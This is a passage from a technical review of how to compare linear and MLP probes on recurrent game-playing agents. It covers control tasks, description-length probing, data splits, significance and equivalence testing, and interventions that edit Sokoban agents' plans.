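Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign random labels to words instead of to single examples, so that the tasks have a structure a probe can learn. An agent's recurrent state hardly ever repeats exactly, so it has no equivalent of a word to label. Shuffling the labels of individual timesteps doesn't solve this, because no probe can predict such labels in new games. Every probe then scores at chance, and the comparison can't be used to measure memorisation.

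Other studies have based their controls on the structure of sequences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all states at the same position in a language model's chain of reasoning one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. It also shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, as a second control. *Refit the Probe* moves whole sequences of labels from one example to another, and its control probes scored no better than a guess based on position alone. In a game, such controls would show how much a probe gains from knowing how long the match has lasted.

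For a closer match to word types, a researcher could divide game situations into types using the simulator. In the football game, the procedure might be as follows:

1. Divide the pitch into 24 cells and record which cell the ball is in and which cell the agent is in. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 types of situation.
2. Give each type a random "yes" or "no", with "yes" about as common as it is for the real feature.
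3. Label every timestep by its type, using the same random labels in all games.
4. Fit the linear and MLP probes with the same settings and the same division of games as for the real feature.
5. Repeat with new random labels, perhaps 20 times, and subtract the average balanced accuracy from the score on the real feature.

If there are too few types, the random labels may resemble the real feature by chance. If the feature is true for half of the types and all types are equally common, a probe that reads only the real feature would score 0.5 on average on the control, but the score would vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 for 24 types and 0.02 for 576. The types must also be finer than the feature. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) runs a selectivity check on agents in tasks governed by a hidden automaton, a machine with a limited set of states. If a control for such a task gave each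 automaton state a random label, any probe that could read the state could also learn the label. But if there are too many types, some appear in the test games and never in the training games, so even perfect memorisation can't reach a score of 1.

A more serious problem is that a probe can do well on this control only if the agent's memory contains the positions of the ball and the agent. If the ball's position is missing from memory, even a huge MLP will score badly and appear selective. The cells also border each other, so an MLP can learn random labels partly by drawing jagged boundaries through a continuous map of the pitch. A linear probe can't do this, even if it has plenty of capacity to memorise unrelated points. The difference between the two probes' control scores then reflects the geometry of positions as well as memorisation. A second control with types based on something else,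 such as the opponents' positions, would show how much the result depends on the choice of types.

### Counting the data a probe needs

Accuracy after training hides how much data a probe needed to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining that one person has to send the labels to another. Both know the network's activations, and they have agreed on a type of probe and how to train it. The labels go out in blocks. After each block, both people fit the same probe to everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length in bits is

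L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

Here K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, S is the number of blocks, and pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels. No probe has been fitted before the first block, so each label in it takes log₂ K bits. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total with each new block. If a probe learns a simple rule early, the later blocks take few bits, but a probe that has to memorise keeps needing extra bits for cases it hasn't seen.

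They tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the LSTMs) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the MLP was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the real labels still took far fewer bits to encode. Voita and Titov also found that code length changed little across ten probe settings, so researchers have less need to search for a selective probe. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

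To compare linear and MLP probes, a researcher can compute one code length with each. Suppose 100,000 yes-or-no labels are sent in three blocks.

| Block | Probe fitted to | Linear, bits per label | MLP, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 labels | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 9,000 | 1,000 labels | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Next 90,000 | 10,000 labels | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Total | | 51,400 bits | 55,900 bits |

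After fitting to all 100,000 labels, the MLP might predict new games slightly better than the linear probe, yet its code is 9% longer because it learned more slowly. On the two-unit feature the order would reverse. The linear probe would pay about 1 bit per label forever, while the MLP would pay almost nothing once it had learned the rule. (For game data, each block should consist of whole games, or the probe will predict timesteps from their neighbours.)

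Code length is a good guide to how regular the relation between states and labels is, but a weaker guide to whether the policy head can easily use a feature. The football agents trained for 80 billion timesteps, so the head might easily use a feature that a probe needs a few hundred thousand examples to learn.

### Untrained networks

Even a network with random weights can make features easy for a probe to read. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) fitted logistic regression to the recurrent states of reinforcement-learning agents, using separate episodes for fitting and testing. In a task that requires remembering a cue, the probe identified the cue from an untrained recurrent cell with a score of 0.94 to 1.00. Training had almost no room to improve on this, so one of the study's six predictions could not be tested. Random weights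 mix each input into the state, where traces of it survive for some time. If the network has enough units, a weighted sum of their activations can often recover those traces.

Hewitt and Liang found something similar in language. A linear probe labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word-level inputs, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second trained layer. The MLP was slightly more accurate on the untrained network, at 97.1% against 97.0%. Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. However, the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that its predictions depended less on the identity of individual words when it used the trained layer.

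For an agent, the most useful comparison is to fit both probes to both the trained and untrained networks. If the MLP scores the same on the trained and untrained states while the linear probe scores much higher on the trained ones, training has made the feature easier to read. If the linear probe does equally well on both, the feature is linearly available, but training for reward may not be the reason. A high MLP score on untrained states suggests that the MLP can rebuild the feature from traces of the input. The Othello study included a random network to check for this.

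The untrained network should process recordings of the trained agent's games, because its own games would be very different and contain few passes or shots to label. The scale of the random weights also affects how long traces of earlier inputs last, so a single untrained network is a weak baseline. The football study reports neither an untrained baseline nor a control task.

### Changing the width of the probe

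Fitting MLPs of several widths shows whether the gap depends on the probe's width. If the held-out score levels off at a small width, a wider probe probably won't change the gap much. If the score is still rising at the largest width, the measured gap is a lower estimate. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the probe is overfitting and needs more games or stronger regularisation. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes level off early, reaching 97.2% accuracy with only ten hidden units.

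Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran such a sweep on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They probed its activations for task progress, defined as 1 − t/T at timestep t of a demonstration lasting T timesteps, so the value falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They used 5,000 simulated demonstrations of ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate.

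Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes with 0 (linear), 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 hidden units. For each width, they fitted one probe to the true labels and another to labels shuffled across all timesteps. They never split a demonstration between the training and validation sets. The true-label probes did much better than the shuffled-label probes even at large widths, and they conclude that progress really is decodable from the layer.

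The shuffled labels make this a weaker test than a control task. They have no connection to the activations, so on new demonstrations no probe can do better than predicting the middle value every time. If progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives an average error of about 0.25 at any probe width. A large difference between the true-label and shuffled-label probes on new demonstrations therefore shows that the true-label probe beats a constant guess, which can be checked without training a second probe. On the training demonstrations, the shuffled labels do measure how much each probe can memorise. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's method would assign a random value to each combination of task and stage, such as the third tenth of the fruit task, and test whether probes learn those values.

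Other experiments in the study show that the sweep could miss whether a probe had learned a general measure of progress. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.95 on the ten tasks, but its output hardly changed when the researchers named a different object in the instruction, so it was evidently relying on the camera images. Probes fitted to a single task had an average R² of only about 0.05 on the other tasks, although the best choice of eight training tasks raised this to about 0.85. New demonstrations of familiar tasks share many visual details with the old ones, so a probe can predict them well without a general measure of progress.

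Bhardwaj and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the robot's raw observations. On unfamiliar episodes, its R² was −2,628, compared with 0.81 for the probe on the model's activations. They take this to mean that progress cannot be recovered linearly from the observations. But a score that far below zero suggests that the probe was badly fitted, and a more strongly regularised one would be a fairer baseline.

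### Strong probes or simple ones

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued for using the strongest probe available when the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain about a feature. Apart from sampling error, every probe underestimates that amount, and the best-performing probe comes closest. On this view, choosing a weaker probe for selectivity only makes the estimate worse.

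Supporters of simple probes usually want to know instead how easily the network's later layers could use the information. Hewitt and Liang add that a good probe should reveal properties of the representation rather than learn the task on its own. They also report an older counterargument, that useful properties may be encoded nonlinearly and a linear probe would miss them.

Selectivity can't settle the matter, because it depends on the representation as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) that control-task accuracy depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang's figures also show this, with the same linear probe reaching a control accuracy of 75.7% on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. A rule such as "use only probes with a selectivity above 20" could therefore accept a probe on one layer and reject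 it on the next. The problem is smaller when a researcher compares two probes on the same frozen agent, since any difference in their control scores then comes from the probes and how they were fitted.

The linear–MLP comparison needs a simple linear probe and a strong MLP. The linear probe stands in for a simple policy head, so making it more powerful would defeat its purpose. Pimentel and colleagues' advice is sound for the MLP, because a weak MLP makes any representation look efficient. The MLP may calculate the feature from other facts in the agent's memory. A researcher needs to rule this out mainly to conclude that the agent itself has worked out the feature and stored it in nonlinear form.

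## Data splits and significance tests

Conclusions about a gap between linear and MLP probes also depend on how the researcher splits the recorded games into training and test sets, and on which significance test they use. The football study split its data by timestep and treated a non-significant difference as evidence of equal performance. Both choices weaken its conclusions, though they don't always skew them in the same direction.

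### Near-copies in the test set

Most statistical formulas assume independent examples, but the timesteps of a game are far from independent. The football agents act every 30 milliseconds, and a player running at 3 metres per second moves 9 centimetres in that time. The label rarely changes either. If the agent stays closest to the ball for two seconds at a time, neighbouring timesteps share a label about 98.5% of the time.

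A random split by timestep puts nearly identical neighbouring timesteps in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues sampled 500,000 of about 750,000 timesteps and trained on two-thirds of the sample in each fold, so each neighbour of a test timestep had a 4/9 chance of being in the training set. The chance that the training set included at least one of the two immediate neighbours was 1 − (5/9)², or 69%. The chance that it included at least one timestep within 150 milliseconds either way was 99.7%. A probe could therefore score well because the test timesteps closely resembled ones it was trained on, without learning a rule that works in other games.

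An MLP can memorise more than a linear probe, so this leakage would normally raise the MLP's score more and widen the gap. If that happened in the football study, leakage may account for part of the 16 significant gaps, and the near-zero gaps for who is closest to the ball become more credible. But leakage can also help a linear probe. For example, pitch size varies between games but stays fixed within each one, and a linear probe that picks up a cue like this could memorise facts that hold for most of a game. Only a rerun in which no game is split between the training and test data would show how large the bias is.

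### Splitting by game

An episode-wise split puts all the data from an episode in either the training set or the test set. Jaderberg and colleagues used one for Capture the Flag in 2018, and several 2026 studies do the same. *When Does Reward Teach State?* divides its probe data 70/30 by episode. *LeHami*, a study of world models for simulated pendulums, also checks that no episode number appears in two sets, and gives each set the same number of episodes for every pendulum design.

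Splitting by item is still common elsewhere. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) reports an R² of 0.91 for a linear probe on a 128-number state, but warns that overlapping windows from one sequence can fall on both sides of the split and inflate the score. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) largely avoids this problem by dividing at most one sequence between the sets.

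A probe's settings should also be chosen without using the test episodes. *MotionMEM* (2026), which probes robot-control policies, holds out one-fifth of its episodes at a time and sets the penalty on large weights using further splits of the remaining episodes. It also weights every episode equally in the score so that long episodes don't dominate.

An episode-wise split stops the leakage but leaves the test timesteps correlated with one another. This matters for McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues use to compare two probes on the same test cases. The test looks only at cases that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If the MLP wins 2,100 of these and the linear probe wins 1,900, then

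χ² = (2,100 − 1,900)² / 4,000 = 10

which gives a p-value of 0.002. But if the disagreements come in runs of 20 neighbouring timesteps, there are really only about 105 wins against 95. Then χ² is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.48.

### A missing asterisk

Two rows of the football table show why a missing asterisk doesn't mean that the linear probe performs as well as the MLP. With five repeats per probe and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the t-statistic is

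t = (MLP score − linear score) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 5)

| Feature | Linear | MLP | Gap | t | p | 95% interval for the gap | Asterisk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate closest to home goal | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.7 | 0.0015 | 0.015 to 0.045 | yes |
| Teammate intercepting the ball | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.13 to 0.21 | no |

The interval for interceptions includes both zero and gaps more than twice as large as any in the football table, so the data barely narrow down the size of the gap. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) points out that failing to disprove the null hypothesis does not prove it.

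Tests recomputed from the published figures do not always match the asterisks. "Passing (at least 5 m)" has scores of 0.84 ± 0.01 and 0.87 ± 0.02, which give a t of 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.02, yet it has no asterisk. Rounding could explain this, since scores that round to these figures could give any t from about 1.5 to 5.7. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether they paired the two probes' scores by subtracting one from the other on each split. Pairing removes noise that affects both probes, so it could make the test much more sensitive on a noisy feature such as interceptions.

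### Repeated splits of the same games

The calculation above treats five repeats as five independent experiments, but every repeat reuses the same games. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction for this. Suppose J train/test splits each give a gap with variance σ², and any two of these gaps have correlation ρ because they share data. The variance of the average gap is

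σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The variance of the average gap never falls below ρσ², however many splits the researcher adds. An error common to all J gaps moves them together and doesn't add to their spread, so their sample variance s² is on average only (1 − ρ)σ². To estimate the variance of the average gap, the researcher must therefore multiply s² by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), whereas the ordinary test multiplies it by 1/J.

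Since ρ is hard to estimate, Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the test set's share of the data, n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test sets. This gives the corrected statistic

t = average gap / √((1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²)

which the researcher compares with a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The substitution is an approximation, and no exact general fix exists. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all data. In simulations on 500 small datasets, Nadeau and Bengio found that the uncorrected test rejected a true null hypothesis far more often than the intended 10% of the time. The corrected test was usually accurate or slightly cautious.

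A worked example in the scikit-learn documentation resembles the probe comparison. It fits a linear and a nonlinear classifier to 100 points in two interlocking crescents, using ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation. The nonlinear classifier has an AUC of 0.94 and the linear one 0.93. An uncorrected t-test gives t = 2.61 and a one-sided p-value of 0.005. Correcting for the overlap between training sets reduces t to 0.75 and raises the p-value to 0.23.

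In threefold cross-validation, the ratio of test to training examples (n₂/n₁) is 1/2. If we treat the football study's five repeats as five such splits, the t of 4.7 for "teammate closest to home goal" falls to about 2.5, and its p-value rises from 0.0015 to about 0.06. These are rough estimates because the table doesn't include the gap for each split.

More repeats would barely help, because going from 5 repeats of threefold cross-validation to 100 would shrink the corrected standard error by only 6%, even though it would shrink the uncorrected one by a factor of 4.5. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which predicts people's cognitive scores from brain data, likewise concludes that only more subjects would make its tests more sensitive. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent is more games. The correction also assumes that the examples are independent, so it suits splits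 by game much better than splits by timestep.

### What 39 tests do to false positives

If no feature had a true gap, 39 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about two false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 86%. But luck can't explain the football results as a whole, because 16 features are asterisked and the MLP is ahead on all of them.

It could explain some of the weaker ones. By the usual convention, which the table does not spell out, one asterisk means a p-value below 0.05, two mean below 0.01 and three mean below 0.001. Six features have one asterisk, six have two and four have three. Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/39, the next with 0.05/38 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The four features with three asterisks pass, the six with one fail,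 and the other six are uncertain. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, aiming for no more than 5% of the reported gaps to be false on average. At least ten features pass it. (Both counts accept the study's p-values, which are probably too small if the tests treated the repeats as independent.)

These corrections make a gap between linear and MLP probes harder to detect. This reduces the risk of falsely claiming a gap, but increases the risk of falsely claiming representational efficiency when that claim rests on finding no significant gap. If a nonsignificant result counts as efficiency, a researcher can make an agent look more efficient by applying a stricter correction, collecting less data or using noisier probes.

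### Testing for a small gap

In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest gap between the MLP and linear probes that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large, so rejecting it supports the claim that the gap is negligible. Because an MLP can reproduce a linear probe, the researcher only needs to check whether a one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap is below the margin.

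The table below applies this to five football features with a margin of 0.05. The upper bound is the gap plus 2.13 × √((1/5 + 1/2) × (s₁² + s₂²)), which uses the Nadeau–Bengio correction. Where the study gives a standard deviation of 0.00, the calculation uses 0.005, the largest value that rounds to 0.00.

| Feature | Gap | Asterisk? | Upper bound | Gap shown to be below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
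| Agent closest to ball | 0.00 | no | 0.01 | yes |
| Ball close to away goal | 0.02 | yes | 0.03 | yes |
| Teammate closest to home goal | 0.03 | yes | 0.06 | no |
| Passing (at least 10 m) | 0.02 | no | 0.09 | no |
| Teammate intercepting the ball | 0.04 | no | 0.33 | no |

The gap for "Ball close to away goal" is real but small enough to ignore under this margin. "Passing (at least 10 m)" has the same measured gap and no asterisk, but its scores are too noisy to support a claim of efficiency. These bounds are illustrative only, because they are based on the study's split by timestep.

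The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results, and the choice is a matter of judgement. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) suggests 0.01 of accuracy as a default, and recommends showing several margins when in doubt. A fixed margin is too wide when both probes score poorly. If the MLP scores 0.64, a linear probe within a margin of 0.05 could still miss over a third of the MLP's lead over chance (0.5). One solution is to require the linear probe to achieve, say, 95% of that lead. The margin is then 0.007 when the MLP scores 0.64 and 0.024 when it scores 0.98.

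A Bayesian version gives the probability that the gap lies within the margin. In scikit-learn's example, the probability that the two classifiers differ by less than 0.01 is 43%, short of the 95% needed to call them equivalent. The data therefore show neither a difference nor equivalence. *Time for a change* (2016) applied this method to 199 comparisons that were significant under an ordinary test. Of these pairs, 6 were practically equivalent and 51 were undecided.

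### Rare events

Positive cases count for half of balanced accuracy, however few there are. The standard deviation of 0.10 for "teammate intercepting the ball" is about what six independent positive cases in a test set would produce if the probe detected half of them. Liu and colleagues do not report how often each feature occurs, but there may have been very few interceptions.

Researchers should count separate events as well as positive timesteps, because an interception labelled over ten timesteps is still one interception. Episode-wise splits make a shortage of events more visible, because a fold might contain no positive cases. Spreading the games that contain the event evenly across the folds helps, but if there are only a few dozen events, researchers need more games.

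### The states an agent visits

The agent's play determines which situations enter the data, and this can hide a gap between the linear and MLP probes. In the two-unit example, the feature is whether the ball and the agent are in the same half. If the agent spends 95% of its time in the home half, a linear probe can predict "same half" whenever the ball is in the home half and be right 95% of the time. The gap is then 5 points instead of the earlier 50, even though the memory encodes the two positions exactly as before.

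*When Does Reward Teach State?* separates the two effects by probing the agent on both its own play and random play. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded their 1,000 evaluation episodes with a random policy, which they chose for its broad coverage of states. The football matches had some built-in variety because the players and the ball started at random positions in the central part of the pitch, both at the beginning of each game and after each goal.

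Random play, however, can put the recurrent state into configurations that never arise in real matches, so the policy head never has to read them there. The agent's own games matter most for a claim about how easily it can use a feature. Broader play shows whether the result depends on the agent's habits.

### One agent or several

The football table reports results for only the best agent the researchers trained. The standard deviations in the table measure how much the scores vary across different splits of the same recordings, so they can't be used to tell whether a second agent, trained from scratch, would show the same gaps.

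Training seeds can matter as much as the choice of probe. In *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, the same linear probe had an R² of 0.91 on one training run and 0.88 on another. That difference is as large as the football study's average gap, though the two studies use different measures. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, one set of five recurrent agents learned to track whether a running count was even. Linear probes on these agents beat always guessing the most common answer by an average of 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±9 points.

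Correcting for repeated splits cannot make up for having too few agents. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026), which uses the Nadeau–Bengio test on project records, notes that the correction does not turn a fixed dataset into a sample of organisations. Agents from the same training population are also not fully independent. In Capture the Flag, losing agents copied the parameters of stronger ones, so agents in the same population could share much of their training history. Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations with their standard method, and the best agent from each would have made a small independent sample.

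With several agents, the analysis is simple. Suppose five separately trained agents have gaps of 0.01, 0.02, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.01 on one feature. The mean is 0.014, the standard error is 0.005, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.025. The bound supports a claim that the average gap is below 0.03, but not below 0.02.

### A protocol for comparing the probes

1. Before fitting anything, write down the features, the score, the margin and the lowest linear score that would count as linearly available.
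2. Train at least five agents from different random seeds, in separate populations if the method uses populations. Record each agent's own games, and a second set with more varied play.
3. Assign whole games to folds and check that no game appears in both training and test sets. For each feature, count the separate events and spread them across the folds.
4. Tune both probes on further splits of the training games, with the same class weights and the same rule for setting the threshold. Run the control tasks and untrained-network baselines on the same folds.
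5. Subtract the linear score from the MLP score on each fold, and average the results to get one gap per agent.
6. Compute an upper bound on the gap across agents and compare it with the margin. If the claim covers many features, apply Holm's procedure to the equivalence tests.
7. Report both probes' scores, the gap and its interval for every feature, including those where the result is inconclusive.

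If only one agent is available, the researcher can split the data by episode, apply the Nadeau–Bengio correction with the training and test set sizes (n₁ and n₂) counted in games, and limit the claim to that agent.

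## Tests of whether the agent uses what the probe finds

An agent can store a fact that never affects its behaviour, so a probe's score doesn't show whether the agent uses the fact, even when better data splits and stricter statistics make the score more reliable. Researchers can test this by changing the agent's recurrent state and observing how its behaviour changes. They can also train agents on tasks whose hidden state they know exactly, then compare what each agent has stored with how well it plays.

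### Stored but unused

A network may carry information that its task doesn't require. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained language models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes could learn to predict it from the models' activations. A game-playing agent may also store facts that don't affect its actions because the recurrent state used to choose actions is often used to estimate future reward too, and a feature may be there only for that estimate.

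In other cases the probe finds something the model uses. Belinkov also reports a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who fitted a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural and used it to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement. A probe's score alone doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Pushing the state along a probe's direction

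The usual intervention adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the recurrent state:

h′ = h + α · w / |w|

Here w is the probe's weight vector and α sets the size of the change. The researcher predicts how the agent would act if the feature had changed, runs the rest of the network on h′, and counts how often the agent acts as predicted. Any large change might alter an action, so the researcher repeats the test with random vectors of the same length.

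Random vectors are a weaker control when the state is large. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of units, which gives 0.18 for 32 units and 0.016 for 4,096. In a large state, a random push barely moves the state along any one direction that the policy head uses, so most meaningful directions would have a larger effect. A stricter control is the direction of another feature that is just as easy to decode but shouldn't affect the action being tested.

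The probe's weights may also be the wrong direction in which to push the agent's activations. Suppose one unit stores z + n and another stores n, where z is the feature (+1 or −1) and n is an unrelated fact that the agent also needs. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) recovers z exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first. But adding (1, −1) to a state with z = −1 turns (n − 1, n) into (n, n − 1), which is the state for z = +1 with n lowered by 1. Either change could alter the agent's behaviour. Adding (2, 0), the difference between the average states for z = +1 and z = −1, would flip z and leave n unchanged.

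A push that has no effect is also ambiguous. If two units carry the same feature, the probe may rely on one while the policy head uses the other. Pushing along the probe's weights would then have no effect, even though the agent uses the feature.

### Rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan

The most thorough interventions on a recurrent agent trained by reward come from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues studied an agent with three ConvLSTM layers, which update three times before each move. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid, here with 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board.

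The researchers probed two features of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each feature has five possible values (up, down, left, right or never), and the labels come from what the agent later did. A 1×1 probe takes the 32 numbers for the square as input and has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also takes the numbers for the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Baseline probes of both sizes take the raw observation as input.

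Most squares have the label "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five values. They present these scores only in a chart, where the probes on the agent's memory score far higher than the baselines at every layer. Moving from 1×1 to 3×3 probes raised the baselines' scores a lot but barely raised those of the probes on the agent's memory, which suggests that the agent stores the plan for each square at that square. The comparison varies the size of a linear probe's input, so it doesn't measure a linear–MLP gap. The baselines are also weak, because nine squares of the board give little information about a route that may cross all of it.

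The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the agent's memory of the squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The route was the agent's own path in half of the tests and a box's path in the other half.

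| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at changing the agent's path. Their success rates varied so much that at layers 2 and 3, at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in over 60% of levels. This is probably because these levels offer only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. The result for boxes at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so the tests were not fully independent.

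Interventions succeeded less often when the vectors were too small to change the plan or large enough to take the memory outside its normal range. Editing only the long route, and not the short one, also reduced success, much more for the agent's path than for boxes.

In another set of 200 levels, the agent blocked a corridor with its first push and always failed unless the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving. Adding the probe's vectors let it solve some of these levels without the wait. At layer 2, the vectors for the agent's own path worked well, but those for box directions worked no better than random ones. The F1 scores differ little between layers, so a feature can be about equally easy to decode at two layers but affect behaviour much more at one of them.

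### Weaker effects on harder levels

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained an agent with the same kind of network for 2 billion steps. It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 42.8% of hard ones. In a later version of the study, they fitted similar linear probes and used a more precise method to edit the agent's memory at about 24,000 points in standard difficult levels. They measured whether each edit changed the agent's next action as intended. The best-case column counts an edit as a success if it could produce any of the alternative actions.

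| Probe | F1 | Success on average | Success in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The probe for the agent's steps decodes its feature fairly well, but edits based on it rarely change the action. In Bush and colleagues' levels, edits to the agent's path succeeded 90–99% of the time, though the two studies measure different things. Success in those levels means following a whole route. The levels also have a long stretch in which the agent only walks, whereas in ordinary play it is often pushing a box.

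In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of the weak result by inspecting all 96 channels of the same network's memory (32 in each layer). They found that many channels directly store a planned direction of movement, and they then edited these channels without using a probe.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
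| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Direction of the box probe | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Direction of the agent probe | 20.7% |

Editing the agent-movement channels worked more than twice as often as using the probe's direction. The probe had evidently found information the agent uses, but its weights were a poor guide to changing it. The probe scores match the earlier study's, so the probe and channel tests may have used different positions. The channels' 53.2% success rate also understates their role. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

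They also erased what individual channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current observation. Erasing the 59 channels that hold the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 points, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels cut it by 41.3. This last comparison controls for the number of channels erased.

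### Replacing the policy head with a probe

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing representational efficiency directly. Their agent's policy head is an MLP with a hidden layer of 256 units. They replaced this head with linear probes that predict the next action at every square, and combined the probes' outputs by taking the average, the maximum and the share that were positive. This readout is much simpler than the original head, though taking a maximum is not linear.

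The simple readout predicted the next action with 77.9% accuracy on medium-difficulty levels. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of getting 30 moves in a row right, a typical solution length. Many of the errors must be harmless, because with the readout in place of the original head, the agent still solved 221 of 486 levels of the usual size from another collection. It could also play on larger boards, which the original head can't process, and solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares.

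For an efficiency claim, this experiment has an advantage over comparing probe scores because it measures how much skill the agent keeps with only a simple readout, so errors count according to how much they harm play. A researcher could do the same with the football agent by training a single linear layer to imitate its policy head and then using that layer to play matches. This would test the head's access to everything in the LSTM at once, without the researcher having to choose which features to probe.

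### Removing a feature

The opposite approach is to delete a feature and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this method for language models:

1. Fit a linear probe for the feature.
2. Remove the part of every state that lies along the probe's weights, replacing h with h − (w · h / |w|²) w.
3. Fit a new probe to the changed states and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.
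4. Run the rest of the model on the changed states and measure its performance.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. A second check was to give the model the true labels back and retrain its output layer, which tested whether losing the feature explained the drop in performance.

The table shows their results for BERT, whose states have 768 dimensions, on predicting words visible in its input. BERT starts at about 94% accuracy on this task.

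| Property removed | Linear probe (always guessing most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
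| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

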